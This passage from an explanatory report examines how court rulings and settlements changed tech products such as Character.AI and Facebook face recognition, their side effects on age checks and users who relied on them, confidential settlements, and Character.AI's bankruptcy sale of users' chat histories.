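The cause of a change is clearest where a court, tribunal or settlement required it, as with Snap, Svea Ekonomi and SafeRent, but those changes were narrow. Character.AI and Facebook went well beyond anything a judge had ordered, but they were under several pressures at once, so the cause is harder to identify. The face-analysis companies were the only ones whose products outsiders measured before and after the changes.

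Most of the changes took more than two years. A child who was 14 when the states sued Meta in 2023 was about 17 when the time limits were agreed. These examples also include only the cases that led to wider change. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt changed only the debts of the people who won.

### Side effects

To keep teenagers out, a company has to check the age of adults too. Character.AI estimates age from people's behaviour, and if that and an outside age-checking service both fail, it asks for a face scan or identity document. Suppose its estimate wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults and misses 10 per cent of minors. With 18 million adults and two million minors, 900,000 adults would have to prove their age, and 200,000 minors would still get through. Documents collected for age checks can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had obtained from one of its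 contractors the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to prove their age.

Some people also lose a product that helped them. When Facebook closed its face recognition system, it acknowledged that blind users would no longer be told which friends were in a photograph. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois because the dog recognises faces. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use Replika and reported their own experience, so the survey can't show how often companions help or harm, but it is a reason to be careful about cutting people off suddenly. Character.AI reduced teenagers' chats from two hours a day to none in less than four weeks, and Jain worried about the effect on those who had become dependent.

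Settlements can hide evidence from later victims. In September 2013, General Motors settled on confidential terms with the parents of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse killed in 2010. An engineer working for their lawyer had discovered that GM had quietly changed the faulty ignition switch, but GM did not start recalling the cars until five months after the settlement. The terms of Garcia's settlement are also secret, so the public cannot tell whether it obliges Character.AI to keep its ban on teenage chats. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company and the families' law firm later issued a joint statement praising Character.AI's "innovative and decisive steps".

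Families may reasonably accept secrecy to protect a dead child's private messages, or because a company may pay more for silence. A court could keep names, messages and settlement amounts confidential and still release the safety evidence. Florida, where Garcia sued, has had a law since 1990 that voids any part of a settlement that conceals a public hazard. Character Technologies could argue that its ban had already removed the hazard.

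In the bankruptcy, the investment fund Octave Fund I offered $10 million in November for the app and its users' chat histories, through a company formed the day before Character Technologies picked it as lead bidder. Brinsa writes that the deal depends on a court order allowing the chats to change hands without asking users again. Customers of Pay By Touch once faced the same uncertainty over their fingerprints. Disney has separately offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The two bids total $30 million, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Unless the auction raises more, families with unsettled claims may have to share what is left with the other creditors.
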